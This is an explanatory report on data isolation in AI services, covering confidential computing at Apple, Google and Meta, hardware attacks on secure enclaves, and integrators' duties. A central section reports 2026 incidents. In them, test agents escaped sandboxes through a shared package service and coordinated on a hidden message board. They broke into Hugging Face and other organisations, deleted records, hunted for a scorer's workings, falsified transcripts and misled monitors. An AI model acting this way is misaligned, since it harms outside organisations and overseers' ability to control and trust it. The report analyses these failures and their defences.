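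Private Cloud Compute routes requests so that a hacked server can decrypt only a small share of them, and the attacker can't steer a particular person's requests to that server. In many other cloud services, every application server holds a login for the whole user database, so one hacked server can expose every user's data.

Apple publishes the software of every production version, so independent researchers can inspect what the log lists. It promises to publish each version within 90 days of adding it to the log, or sooner if an update is available. Devices may therefore send data to a version for weeks before researchers can study it, but Apple can't later deny having used it, because removing an entry from the log would be detectable.

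Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a comment by a security company, notes that Apple's promise to keep no data can hold when servers only answer requests. It would fail if Apple used the servers to train models, because training retains something of the data. Apple mentions only answering requests in its description.

In 2026, Apple began running part of the system in Google's data centres on NVIDIA GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes extra precautions for hardware that Apple doesn't own. Apple keeps a cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware in the fleet, and it can add entries but can't change or remove old ones. For components that could leak data, Apple requires attestation from at least two independent manufacturers, so a flaw in one company's attestation would not be enough to fool the device. Apple planned to phase in the full set of protections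 over the summer.

### Google's and Meta's versions

Google's Private AI Compute, from November 2025, runs the company's Gemini models on TPUs, processors that Google designs. The user's device checks only the first server it contacts. That server and the next one verify each other's software, and so on until the request reaches the model. Google says its administrators can't read user data even in an emergency. By default, nothing may leave the system through logs or monitoring, and each exception needs its own rule.

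Outsiders can verify less about Google's system than about Apple's. At launch, Google published the fingerprints of its programs but not the programs themselves, which it showed to auditors. It planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence in a later release. The security company NCC Group (2025) spent 100 person-days reviewing the design, but its review excluded the phone apps and the AMD-based platform that protects several parts of the system.

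Meta built a similar system, Private Processing, for AI features in WhatsApp such as message summaries. Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) explains that the phone compares the server's fingerprint with a record kept by another company. PPC Land's *Meta's WhatsApp Incognito Chat puts AI conversations in a black box* identifies that company as Cloudflare. Meta's *Private Processing technical whitepaper* says the system aims to prevent anyone without authorisation from adding, removing or changing code on the protected server.

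Before launch, auditors found ways around that goal. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) reports 28 problems, eight of them severe. Three show how attestation can pass on a server that isn't safe:

- The server loaded some settings after the chip had taken the fingerprint. A malicious insider could have used them to add code that records messages, and the fingerprint would still have matched.
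- The phone relied on the server's own statement of which security updates it had installed. A server with old, vulnerable software could have claimed to be up to date.
- Attestation reports carried nothing that tied them to one connection. After breaking into a protected server once, an attacker could have reused its report indefinitely to make a fake server look genuine.

Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four. It left eight minor ones unfixed and published its reasons. The auditors concluded that the faults lay in how Meta had built and deployed the system, not in confidential computing itself. Anyone who relies on another company's system has to either hope that its engineers avoided the same mistakes or ask for an equally thorough audit.

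NCC Group (2025) also reviewed Meta's design. It found no way in the source code to use the data for other purposes, but noted that the guarantees depend mainly on AMD and NVIDIA technologies with "imperfect track records".

### Attacks on the hardware

Those records include successful physical attacks. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026) placed a device between a server's processor and its memory to observe the encrypted data passing through. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000, but their device cost less than $1,000.

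The attack exploits a design choice in current chips, which encrypt the same data at the same place in memory identically each time. An observer can therefore recognise repetitions and work backwards from them. The researchers obtained the key that a fully updated Intel machine uses to sign attestations. With it, they could make unprotected machines pass as protected ones, including in checks that involved NVIDIA's GPUs. Intel has indicated that a software update can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

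Intel and AMD exclude physical attacks from what these products are meant to prevent. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that well-guarded data centres are safer, since the attacker has to install a device in the machine. This argument works well for thieves from outside, but it is weaker if the customer wants protection from the provider, because the provider employs the guards. Asad and colleagues acknowledge that a customer who relies on AMD's protection distrusts the cloud company to operate the software but has to trust it with the hardware.

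Apple tries to close this gap for its own servers. It photographs components at high resolution before sealing each server, fits a switch that detects tampering, and has an outside observer monitor checks at the data centre. Even if an attacker defeated these protections on one machine, the random routing would prevent them from choosing whose data they got.

Some attacks need no physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted the root secret behind attestation on an older generation of AMD server chips. Anyone who has a chip's secret can forge reports for that chip, so a device that trusts the affected chips could send its data to an impostor. A provider can exclude older chips from its list of approved hardware, but only if it knows which ones are affected.

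### The cost of protection

Published measurements of the slowdown vary widely:

| Hardware | Setup | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H100 | Research test, 2025 | 4 to 8% |
| NVIDIA H100 | Google's cloud, 2026 | 15 to 17% |
| NVIDIA B200 | Carefully configured, 2026 | 1 to 3% |
| NVIDIA B200 | Standard software, 2026 | 30 to 40% |

The first row comes from *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which found that the loss shrank with larger batches and longer inputs. The second is based on *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026), which tested two models on a single GPU. In those tests, the first token also took 22 to 28 per cent longer to arrive.

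Asad and Grunseid's tests on the newer B200, in the last two rows, suggest why the results differ so much. The GPU calculates as fast as before, but encryption adds about 12 microseconds to each command sent to it. In a simulated model that needed 181 commands per token, the protected version took 2.4 times as long. When the software recorded all the commands once and replayed them as a single bundle, the protected version took only 4 per cent longer. Both researchers work for a company that sells confidential computing, so they have an interest in reporting low overheads, but they also report the poor results of standard software.

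A provider with 1,000 busy GPUs would need to buy about 31 more to make up for a 3 per cent loss, and about 205 more for a 17 per cent loss. The 1 to 3 per cent range applies only to answering requests. Training on eight protected GPUs was 10 to 13 per cent slower, because the GPUs exchange far more encrypted data with each other during training.

### What a protected server can still reveal

Attestation identifies the software a server is running but doesn't show that the software is correct. If the approved program has a bug that looks up the wrong block of the KV cache, it will send Anna's text to Ben even though the chip protects the cache from the provider's staff. The fingerprint will still match, because the program with the bug is the one everyone approved.

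GIFT-CC addresses this by combining confidential computing with separate keys for each user. Publishing the software also helps because researchers can look for such bugs, though an attacker may find them first.

The protection also ends when data leaves the server. If the manager's assistant sends a message through a mail connector, the mail provider receives readable text and applies its own rules on staff access and retention. An AI provider that can't read conversations can't review them for abuse in the usual way, so any automatic checks have to run inside the protected server, as part of the software that users are asked to trust.

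## How isolation held when capable models tested it

In 2026, some of the hardest tests of these boundaries came from AI companies' own models. Before releasing a model, a company measures how well it can attack computer systems, and removes some of the usual safeguards to see its full ability. The test environment then has to contain a capable attacker without those safeguards. Several environments failed, and models broke into other organisations' systems.

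### The separation OpenAI intended

OpenAI's research system gave each run its own container and set network limits separately, so OpenAI could let an agent use a command line and install software without letting it browse freely. Because containers were not supposed to contact public package sources directly, they installed software through Artifactory, a package service that OpenAI hosted inside the research environment.

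All these containers depended on the same package service, Artifactory, and many logged in to it with the same credential. Artifactory wasn't designed to keep its users' activity apart, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Agents in separate containers could see traces of each other's work and leave files for each other. In May they began using the service as a message board. The shared credential allowed this, so they didn't need a software flaw.

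The service could also make outside connections that the containers couldn't, so when agents found flaws in it, they gained a route to the internet. The Stack, a technology news site, contrasts this with Bhardwaj's case for microVMs, saying OpenAI's engineers were strengthening the sandbox while paying too little attention to the vulnerable service that connected it to the outside. A microVM connected to the same service would have left that route open.

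### Fifty-five days to containment

| Date in 2026 | Event | OpenAI's response | Days before containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reached the internet without approval | An internal team noticed some of this activity around the same time | 55 |
| 27 June | An alert revealed agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced it to a cybersecurity test and let the run continue | 23 |
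| 5 July | A second alert followed an outage, and responders found that agents had administrator access to the package service | OpenAI rebuilt the service and removed the shared credential from new work | 15 |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again through a different flaw | OpenAI had not yet detected this | 12 |
| 11 July | Agents began breaking into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data | OpenAI had not yet detected this | 9 |
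| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in, a day after a further alert | OpenAI stopped the tests and cut off network access | 0 |

The monitoring tool worked on 27 June and responders found the message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run could continue. Stopping all such tests then would have come two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

After the second alert, OpenAI blocked the flaws it knew about and kept the shared service. The leaders responsible for incident response did not learn how significant the message board was. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July, and agents were online again the next day. OpenAI now accepts that some early signs could have led it to respond sooner.

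A fault in the test, ExploitGym, gave the agents a reason to keep looking for a way out. In each task, a model has to exploit a given flaw in a piece of software. The 898 tasks included 198 that no model had ever solved, some of which were probably impossible. The unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

### What the agents reached

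At Hugging Face, the agents ran commands on 41 production workers, the programs that process customers' datasets. They also obtained credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. In under 13 hours they went from controlling one worker to administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

The agents also attacked OpenAI. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) reports that the agents gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure and credentials for several internal systems. In a separate run, another model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had to rebuild the affected systems because stopping an agent doesn't remove what it has stored.

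One boundary between tenants seems to have held. On Modal, a cloud service, the agents took over a customer's application that required no login and used it as a base for the attack. Modal confirmed that its platform and the isolation between its customers were not compromised. This is only modest evidence that the isolation is strong, because OpenAI describes no attempt by the agents to break it.

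OpenAI said the July incident did not affect customer data, but that statement does not cover its other incidents. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that in some of those, agents leaked ChatGPT users' private images, and a Fortune headline gives the number as 53. A barrier around the customer database can't protect copies of the data in a research environment.

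OpenAI also says the models ran without the safeguards of its public products: the classifiers that block cyberattacks, the standing instructions to stay within bounds, and the second model that reviews risky actions.

METR provides an independent account of part of the incident. Two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the main message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed to be looking mainly for information about how the test's automatic scorer worked.

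This account can't confirm OpenAI's statement about customer data. The investigation did not cover the attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure or the company's remedies, and METR had not seen OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI could also remove non-public information, although METR says it marked every removal that mattered to its conclusions.

METR found that agents had falsified small parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. This is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors use. If METR is right, a provider needs records that the agent can't influence, as well as the agent's transcript, to reconstruct an incident.

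### Anthropic's open test environments

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records, and on 30 July it reported three incidents. It later found a fourth. All four took place in test environments that the same outside partner had built. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open, so Claude had no barrier to break. Anthropic describes these consequences:

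- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 systems installed. It used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the test's fictional target. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records.
- An internal research model broke into unrelated organisations' accounts and stopped when it recognised that they were real.
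- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task.

The fourth case happened in January 2026, and Anthropic found it in August. Its first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a batch from runs that also had internet access. Staff discovered the gap while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using Claude to review the 9.2 million that a simpler scan had flagged, and found no further case of similar or greater severity.

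Anthropic's separate review of its recent internal tests was more encouraging. Anthropic found no case in which a model broke through the company's sandbox tooling to reach forbidden outside resources. It also found configuration mistakes that models had used, but none led to a compromise outside the sandbox. This fits Anthropic's experience with its products. However, Anthropic conducted the review itself and used automated monitors, which can miss things.

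METR has agreed to investigate the four incidents, with access to transcripts and staff. Its November 2026 report on Anthropic covers the use of AI to speed up research. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that the report is separate from the hacking investigation.

Closing the internet connection would have prevented Anthropic's four incidents, but some tests need internet access. In one test, the UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol access without telling it what it could use the access for. According to OpenAI, the model took two unsanctioned actions, and the institute considers the missing instructions a possible cause. Because the network boundary was open, the test depended on the model's behaviour and on someone watching it.

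### Further cases at OpenAI

OpenAI has since acknowledged dozens more incidents of unauthorised activity, some of which affected government websites in the United States and Australia. The Australian case involved Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It happened in June, before OpenAI contained its agents in July, so it is not evidence of how well the later remedies work.

On 20 September, an internal OpenAI model was trying to identify a person mentioned in a blog, a task that did not include internet access. OpenAI's filtering of name lookups was too weak, and the model used this gap to send questions to an outside chatbot. Exame's *OpenAI reforça isolamento de IAs após acesso indevido à internet* (2026) reports that the monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing it three minutes later. But the run continued for about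 another two and a half hours because the automatic stop that staff expected did not happen, which caused confusion.

Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports the 2.5-hour delay alongside a push by US lawmakers for AI "kill switches". Detection had become much faster since the summer, but the delay was still long compared with the July attack. It was about a fifth of the time agents took in that attack to spread from one Hugging Face worker to several groups of machines.

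OpenAI paused training and internal use of its most capable models for 11 days and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). It has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. The September case may also have been wider than OpenAI reported. Kahn writes that the research firm Transluce found signs that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. OpenAI had not responded to his questions about this.

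### When two layers can fail together

A second barrier adds much less protection if it can fail for the same reason as the first. The chance that both fail is:

chance that the first fails × chance that the second fails when the first has failed

Suppose a sandbox and a network filter each fail once in 1,000 trials. If their failures are independent, they fail together once in a million trials. But if both depend on a component that also fails once in 1,000 trials, and its failure opens a way past both, they fail together about once in 1,000 trials.

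METR reports that OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in its July tests. For 20,000 runs, the difference looks like this:

| Relationship between the layers | Chance that both fail | Expected failures in 20,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 1 in 1 million | 0.02 |
| The second fails in a tenth of the cases where the first has failed | 1 in 10,000 | 2 |
| One shared component can defeat both | About 1 in 1,000 | 20 |

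The failure rates are invented, and the calculation assumes the runs are independent. But OpenAI's agents shared what they found, so one agent's success made the others more likely to succeed.

On 9 July, an agent gained full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, but OpenAI's network controls, the second layer of isolation, blocked it. The agent then got out through the package service, which those controls allowed it to contact.

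Monitors can also fail because they rely on what the model writes. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's written reasoning after a run. They would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they accepted the model's repeated statements that its environment was simulated. The reviewer in Claude Code's auto mode never sees the main model's explanations, but it would still have blocked only two of the three incidents Anthropic tested.

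### Do these failures apply to the public service?

There are good reasons not to apply these results directly to ChatGPT or Claude. The tested agents were told to attack something, worked for many hours and sometimes faced impossible tasks, unlike an assistant that analyses spreadsheets for a shop manager. After the July incident, OpenAI repeated the ExploitGym test with the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, and found that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure outside the task could fall by a factor of more than 100. In Anthropic's tests, the cybersecurity classifiers that ship with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all three of the July disclosures.

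These are the companies' own results, and OpenAI calls some of its experiments preliminary. At the scale of a public service, even a hundredfold reduction would leave some harmful attempts for the sandboxes to contain.

Like the research systems, the public products use containers and virtual machines, fetch software packages and give agents credentials. They also share some of the same models. GPT-5.6 Sol was commercially available, although the version in the July attack had reduced safeguards. Customers can also bring other models, and OpenAI expects many outside models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Someone could deliberately use such a model to attack a public sandbox, and the provider's training and classifiers would have no control over it.

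Outside testers have found weaknesses closer to the public products. According to OpenAI, the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, found two vulnerabilities in the released ChatGPT Agent in 2025. In October 2026, METR and Redwood described several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal system, found during a pilot review earlier that year. OpenAI told them it had patched all those affecting its production safeguards, so at least some were not confined to research.

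The research failures are therefore poor evidence of how often one ChatGPT or Claude user could reach another's data. None of the accounts describes an agent moving from one customer's sandbox into another's on either service. The failures are better evidence of a design risk. If many public sandboxes rely on one package service, proxy or login, a capable model may find a way through it, even if each sandbox is sound.

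### The remedies and their tests

OpenAI required microVMs and two layers of network limits, and removed the package service from its research containers. After the September incident, it added two more blocks, either of which would have stopped that access by itself.

OpenAI also expanded its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity, and staff should pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. OpenAI says this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. But the team also had an alert on 27 June, so the pause rule may matter more than the earlier warning.

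Anthropic's new classifier works faster because it blocks a suspicious action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company also moved its high-risk cybersecurity sandboxes to stronger isolation. It now asks outside testers to check before every test that the sandbox is sealed, to keep keys outside it and to make sure the task is solvable. Prompts should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that it has no access.

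These remedies have gone through very different amounts of testing:

| Remedy | Company's own test | Independent test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's microVMs and network layers | Agents escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet, and OpenAI then fixed the flaws | No published result |
| OpenAI's monitoring | It quickly flagged the September incident, but the automatic stop failed | METR and Redwood found a way to hide hundreds of actions and have not verified the fixes |
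| Anthropic's blocking classifier | It reliably caught the behaviour seen in the incidents | No published result |
| Anthropic's stronger sandboxes | Its models are still trying to find weaknesses | No published result |

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company's finding that agents in its test could also move between systems and communicate across isolation boundaries. Exame notes that researchers had given the agents code and hints, so the test doesn't show how often an agent would succeed without help. OpenAI found no internet route that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, but this doesn't rule out a more difficult route, or one that the monitors would detect too late.

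The review by METR and Redwood was earlier in 2026, so its results may not apply to the monitoring OpenAI uses now. Researchers interviewed for Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) doubt that better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. OpenAI considers its protections good enough to resume training but accepts that future models may find other gaps.

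## What the provider's isolation guarantees to companies that build on it

An integrator is a company that builds its own product on an AI provider's model, and its customers are the end users. For example, a tutoring company might have an app that helps 50,000 pupils at 80 schools with their homework, with the company's server sending every pupil's question to the provider under the same API key.

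The provider treats the tutoring company as one tenant. It keeps the company's data away from other customers but does not separate one pupil's data from another's. If the company's server requests the wrong pupil's essay with a valid API key, the provider returns the essay, and its isolation has worked as designed. The company is responsible for keeping pupils' data separate, a division of work that cloud companies call shared responsibility.

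### Two pupils and one API key

Clara and David go to different schools and use the same app. When they log in, the company's server checks their passwords, because the provider has no record of either pupil's login. The server then loads their earlier conversations, which the company may store itself or leave with the provider. If the company uses OpenAI's conversations function, OpenAI keeps each conversation until the company deletes it. Wherever the conversations are stored, the company's own records link each pupil to theirs, and an error in those records could put David's homework into Clara's prompt.

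When a tutoring company begins two pupils' prompts with the same 2,000 tokens of instructions, the provider can reuse its prompt cache. OpenAI separates caches by organisation, but the pupils share the company's organisation, so by default a fast reply could reveal to one pupil what another had sent. The company can prevent this by giving each pupil's requests a different cache key, a label that separates cached text.

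Separate cache keys cost money. On most of OpenAI's recent models, writing text to the cache costs 1.25 times the normal input price and reading it back costs a tenth. Suppose each pupil sends ten questions while the cached copy lasts, and input costs $1 per million tokens:

| Who shares the cached instructions | Cost of the instructions for 500,000 questions |
|---|---|
| No caching | $1,000 |
| Each pupil separately | $215 |
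| Pupils at the same school | About $100 |
| All pupils | About $100 |

Separating the schools costs almost nothing, though classmates could still test for each other's texts. Separating every pupil adds about $115.

When a company builds on Anthropic's API and one of its users uploads a file, the file gets an identifier, and any API key with access to the company's workspace can open it. Anthropic tells companies never to accept file identifiers from end users, because one user could then read another's files. Instead, the company's server has to record who owns each file and look up the identifier itself.

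The app also searches textbooks and old essays for passages. OpenAI's *Retrieval* describes filters that restrict a search to files with certain attributes, so the company can label each essay with its owner and filter by that label. As with a shared database table, a request without the filter may return passages from any pupil's essays. A separate index for each school would limit the exposure to one school's essays.

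David asks for a chart of his practice scores, and the model writes code to draw it. Anthropic's *Code execution tool* promises full isolation between containers, and OpenAI's *Code Interpreter* describes each container as a fully sandboxed virtual machine. This isolation should stop David's code from breaking into Clara's container, but it cannot stop the company's server from opening hers on David's behalf.

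That mistake is possible because companies can reuse containers. Anthropic starts a new container for each request unless the company sends the identifier of an earlier one, which works for up to 30 days. OpenAI discards a container's data after 20 minutes without use. In its automatic mode, OpenAI may reuse an active container that appears earlier in the model's context. If the company's server mistakenly put part of Clara's conversation into David's prompt, David's code could run in the container that holds her files.

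Anthropic's container has no network access, while OpenAI's *Containers* includes a setting for a list of permitted domains. An integrator that uses this list has to consider what else a program could do at each domain, as Anthropic learned from Cowork.

To recommend exercises, the app reads marks from the schools' gradebooks through a connector. If the company uses one token for all 80 schools, its server becomes a confused deputy that can fetch any pupil's marks for any other pupil. A separate token for each school limits the damage if the server chooses the token based on the pupil's login, never the text of a request. Gaire and colleagues write that many vendors of MCP software leave security hardening to integrators or end users.

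Pupils share the company's quotas too. OpenAI allows each organisation 100 Code Interpreter requests a minute. A class of 30 would exceed that if each pupil sent four requests in the same minute, and charts could then fail for pupils at other schools. The company therefore needs its own limit for each pupil or school.

OpenAI accepts an identifier for each end user. *Prompt Cache Routing + the `user` Parameter*, a discussion on its developer forum, distinguishes this identifier, which OpenAI uses to track end users, from the cache key. The identifier may help OpenAI trace misuse to one end user, but it does not separate one user's data from another's.

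### Who separates what

This table sets out the division for the tutoring company. Where the providers' documentation differs, the second column names them.

| Part of the product | What the provider separates | What the integrator must separate | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation history | One customer's account from another's | Each pupil's conversations | How long each function keeps data, and how deletion works |
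| Prompt caches | OpenAI: organisations. Anthropic: workspaces on its own API, organisations on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI | Pupils or schools | Counts of cached tokens in replies |
| Uploaded files and search indexes | Anthropic: files by workspace. OpenAI: search filters are available, but the integrator sets them | The owner of each file, and the filter for each search | Which API keys can open which files |
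| Code containers | Each container from the others and from the host | Which pupil may use which container | The type of sandbox, and a summary of outside attack tests |
| Tool credentials | Little, if a third party runs the connector | A token for each school or pupil | The connector operator's permissions and audit report |
| Quotas | Organisations, and at Anthropic also workspaces | Each pupil's share | Current limits and spending alerts |
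| Logs | OpenAI: retention settings by organisation or project | The company's own logs | Confirmation that the setting covers the project in use |
| Staff access | The provider's staff from customer data, under its own rules | The company's staff from pupils' data | Audit results on staff access |

The company can have the provider enforce some of the separation between pupils by dividing its account into workspaces. According to Anthropic's *Workspaces*, an API key works only within one workspace, and an organisation can have up to 100 workspaces. The company could therefore give a workspace to each of its 80 schools, but not to each of its 50,000 pupils. A missed check on a file would then expose the files of about 625 pupils on average, instead of all 50,000. The company could also set separate spending and request limits for each school. However, its server would have to choose the right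 API key for each pupil, and a mistake would open the wrong school's workspace.

Workspaces give less protection if the company buys Claude through certain cloud platforms. Anthropic says that prompt caches on Amazon Bedrock and Vertex AI are separated by organisation, so pupils from all the schools could share one. Pennas and colleagues had found documentation saying that caches on Vertex AI are separated by project. A company that relies on this separation should ask Google which description applies to Claude.

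Google Cloud will turn off Claude's prompt caching for particular projects if the customer contacts support, and it then rejects any request that has caching switched on. Turning caching off prevents pupils from testing the cache, but the customer loses the savings. A customer may not notice which company's rules apply. Anthropic says Claude Code's cache is in whichever infrastructure serves the model, which depends on how the customer logs in.

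Documented boundaries also change, as Anthropic's did for prompt caches. OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* announced that the Assistants API, an older way to store documents and conversations, would shut down on 26 August 2026. A company that relied on that API to keep pupils' data separate would have had to rebuild that separation. Integrators should keep dated copies of the pages they rely on and recheck those pages before each renewal.

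The company's own logs may contain complete prompts, which a developer looking for a bug can read. Anthropic has a restricted developer role that cannot download files, but organisation administrators automatically control every workspace. When an employee leaves, most API keys keep working because they belong to the workspace rather than the person, so the company has to replace any key the employee could have copied.

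### What a contract adds

Schools will probably want the tutoring company to show that it has a contract with its AI provider. OpenAI offers a data-processing agreement and says it helps customers comply with privacy laws, including FERPA, the US law on pupils' education records. Such an agreement typically sets out what the provider may do with the data, which of its own suppliers may handle it, when it deletes the data and how it reports a breach.

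The agreement gives the company a claim if the provider breaks these terms, but it does not cover the company's own mistakes. If the company's server sends Clara's essay to David, the provider has done what the server requested, and the company is accountable to the schools.

A contract's definition of customer data can leave out information derived from that data. Google Cloud's caching feature for Claude uses hashes, which are fingerprints of data, and Google says that its additional protections for "Customer Data" do not cover them. Google also says it uses the hashes only for caching. A hash reveals much less than a pupil's essay, but a lawyer who read only the main agreement might assume that it protected everything derived from the essay.

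Customers with zero data retention must ensure that their own users follow OpenAI's policies, so the tutoring company would have to watch for misuse itself. OpenAI can also, after written notice, make certain models ineligible for a customer's zero data retention. Under one alternative arrangement, OpenAI stores the content in encrypted logs that staff may not review unless the law requires it. A company that has promised schools that nobody stores their pupils' text would then have to switch models or revise its promise.

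OpenAI removes search indexes from its servers 30 days after the customer deletes them. If a school expects a company that builds on OpenAI to delete someone's data as soon as they leave, the company cannot do so for data it has put in such an index.

Many technology contracts limit liability to the fees from the previous 12 months. Suppose the company pays the provider $120,000 a year, and a leak that is the provider's fault costs $10 for each of 50,000 pupils in notices and support, or $500,000 in total. Under that limit, the company could recover at most $120,000, or 24 per cent of the total, and it would first have to prove that the provider was at fault.

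Contracts should also state how soon the provider must report an incident and when that period begins. The European Union's data protection law requires a company that handles data for another to report a breach to it "without undue delay". The company responsible for the data generally has 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to tell the regulator. News of a breach may have to pass from a supplier to the provider, the tutoring company, the school and finally the parents. If each of these four steps takes three days, the parents find out after 12 days.

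### Why an audit does not measure isolation

Providers often answer security questions with a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines an organisation's controls, such as the rule that a manager must approve access to customer data. A Type 1 report assesses the design of the controls on a single date. A Type 2 report also tests whether they worked over a period, often three to 12 months. An ISO 27001 certificate confirms that an organisation's system for managing information security meets the standard. It usually lasts three years, with smaller audits in between.

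An integrator should check several parts of the report before relying on it:

- **Scope.** The report may cover the developer interface but leave out a new agent product or the research clusters.
- **Period.** If the report ends in June and the provider launched its code containers in September, nobody has audited them. Providers sometimes bridge the gap with a letter, but the letter is their own statement.
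- **Exclusions.** A report can leave out the controls of suppliers such as the cloud company that owns the machines. Those suppliers have separate reports.
- **Exceptions.** The auditor lists tests that failed, and a report with exceptions can still have a favourable overall opinion.
- **Customer duties.** The report lists controls that it assumes the customer operates, such as protecting API keys and removing former employees.

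Even a clean audit report leaves the question of isolation largely open. Suppose an auditor checks 25 of the year's grants of staff access for a manager's approval. If one grant in 100 had no approval, there is a 78 per cent chance that all 25 in the sample would have been approved. The check also covers only approvals, so it would not reveal lookups that return the wrong pupil's record. If the tutoring app makes a million lookups a day and one in a million goes wrong in this way, about one record leaks every day.

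An audit can still show that a provider has a process for removing access and that people follow it, which an integrator cannot check from outside. To learn about isolation, the integrator should request more specific evidence, such as a summary of tests in which outside experts tried to reach one test account's data from another. The summary should give the date, the products tested, the testers' level of access and any faults not yet fixed.

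### Asana's connector and Mixpanel's analytics

In June 2025, Asana, which makes work management software, told customers that a fault in its MCP server could have exposed one organisation's data to the server's users in other organisations. Asana had launched the server on 1 May and found the fault on 4 June. It took the server offline and restored it on 17 June. The fault affected about 1,000 customers, and Asana attributed it to a software bug, not an attack.

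An AI provider's sandboxes and caches could not have prevented this leak, because the mix-up happened on Asana's side, before the data reached any model. A similar fault in the tutoring company's gradebook connector could show David the marks of pupils at another school, even if the company's own checks all worked. The company could reduce this risk by comparing the school named in each returned record with the school of the pupil who asked.

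The Mixpanel breach of November 2025 involved one of OpenAI's own suppliers, an analytics company that OpenAI had used on the website where developers manage their API accounts. According to OpenAI's notice, Mixpanel discovered on 9 November that an attacker had exported some customer data, and gave OpenAI the affected data on 25 November. OpenAI announced the breach the next day and stopped using Mixpanel.

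The data could include account holders' names, email addresses, approximate locations, browser details and organisation identifiers. OpenAI said that no prompts, API keys, passwords or payment details were exposed. The tutoring company's pupils would therefore have had their conversations kept safe, but a stranger might know which employees managed the account. The stranger could then send one of them a convincing email as a first step towards stealing the API key that serves all 50,000 pupils.

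A notice period also gives limited protection when a supplier is breached. Mixpanel delivered the data 16 days after discovering the breach, so a provider that reports within a day of receiving the facts can still reach its customers more than two weeks after the theft. An integrator can judge such a breach sooner if it has a list of the provider's suppliers and the data each one receives.

### When one school's traffic blocks another's

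Many companies that build on a provider's models put a gateway between their app and the models. This software gives each customer a separate key and quota and chooses a model server for each request. *Cooldown Landmines* (Gao, Chen et al., 2026) tested LiteLLM, a widely available gateway, and found that one customer could block another even though their quotas were separate.

The gateway keeps one record of failing model servers for all tenants. After an error, it stops sending anyone's requests to that server for a cooldown period (five seconds by default). This spares tenants repeated failures if the server is broken, but needlessly keeps them from using a working server if the error concerned only one tenant or the server has already recovered.

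Gao and colleagues found both problems. In one case, the gateway refused a tenant's requests for exceeding its limit, then recorded the refusals as failures of a model server, which it identified from unverified information in the request. Two refused requests were enough to divert another tenant to a backup server, although neither request had reached a model.

In the other case, one tenant's permitted traffic used up a server's capacity, and the cooldown outlasted the shortage. With a 15-second cooldown, the gateway was still refusing the other tenant after 3, 6 and 9 seconds, even though the servers answered direct requests at those times. In a further test without tenant quotas, a 40-second cooldown blocked the other tenant for 98 times as long as the burst of traffic that triggered it.

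Suppose a company's contract with a German school requires pupils' data to stay in the European Union. If a rush of homework at another school puts the European servers into cooldown, the gateway can either send the German pupils' questions to a server in the United States or refuse them. In tests of this situation, the gateway broke the location rule in all 20 trials with backup servers allowed and refused the requests in all 20 with backups disabled. No pupil sees another's essay in either case, but the company may break its contract or leave the pupils without help.

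Blocked requests can also change an answer. Some applications put the same question to several models and take the most common reply. In a test with five voters, the researchers blocked four. The remaining voter then decided every question, which reversed all eight decisions that had previously gone against it, including five correct ones. Requiring at least three replies prevented the wrong decisions but left all nine questions undecided.

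The researchers' main remedy gives each tenant its own cooldown after a capacity error but still shares records of broken servers across tenants. In five test runs, the original gateway sent 54 of 60 requests from the other tenant to a backup after the main servers had recovered, while the version with separate cooldowns sent none. But each tenant then has to discover a real shortage for itself, and with 64 tenants, the median number of requests to the overloaded servers rose from 15 to 209.

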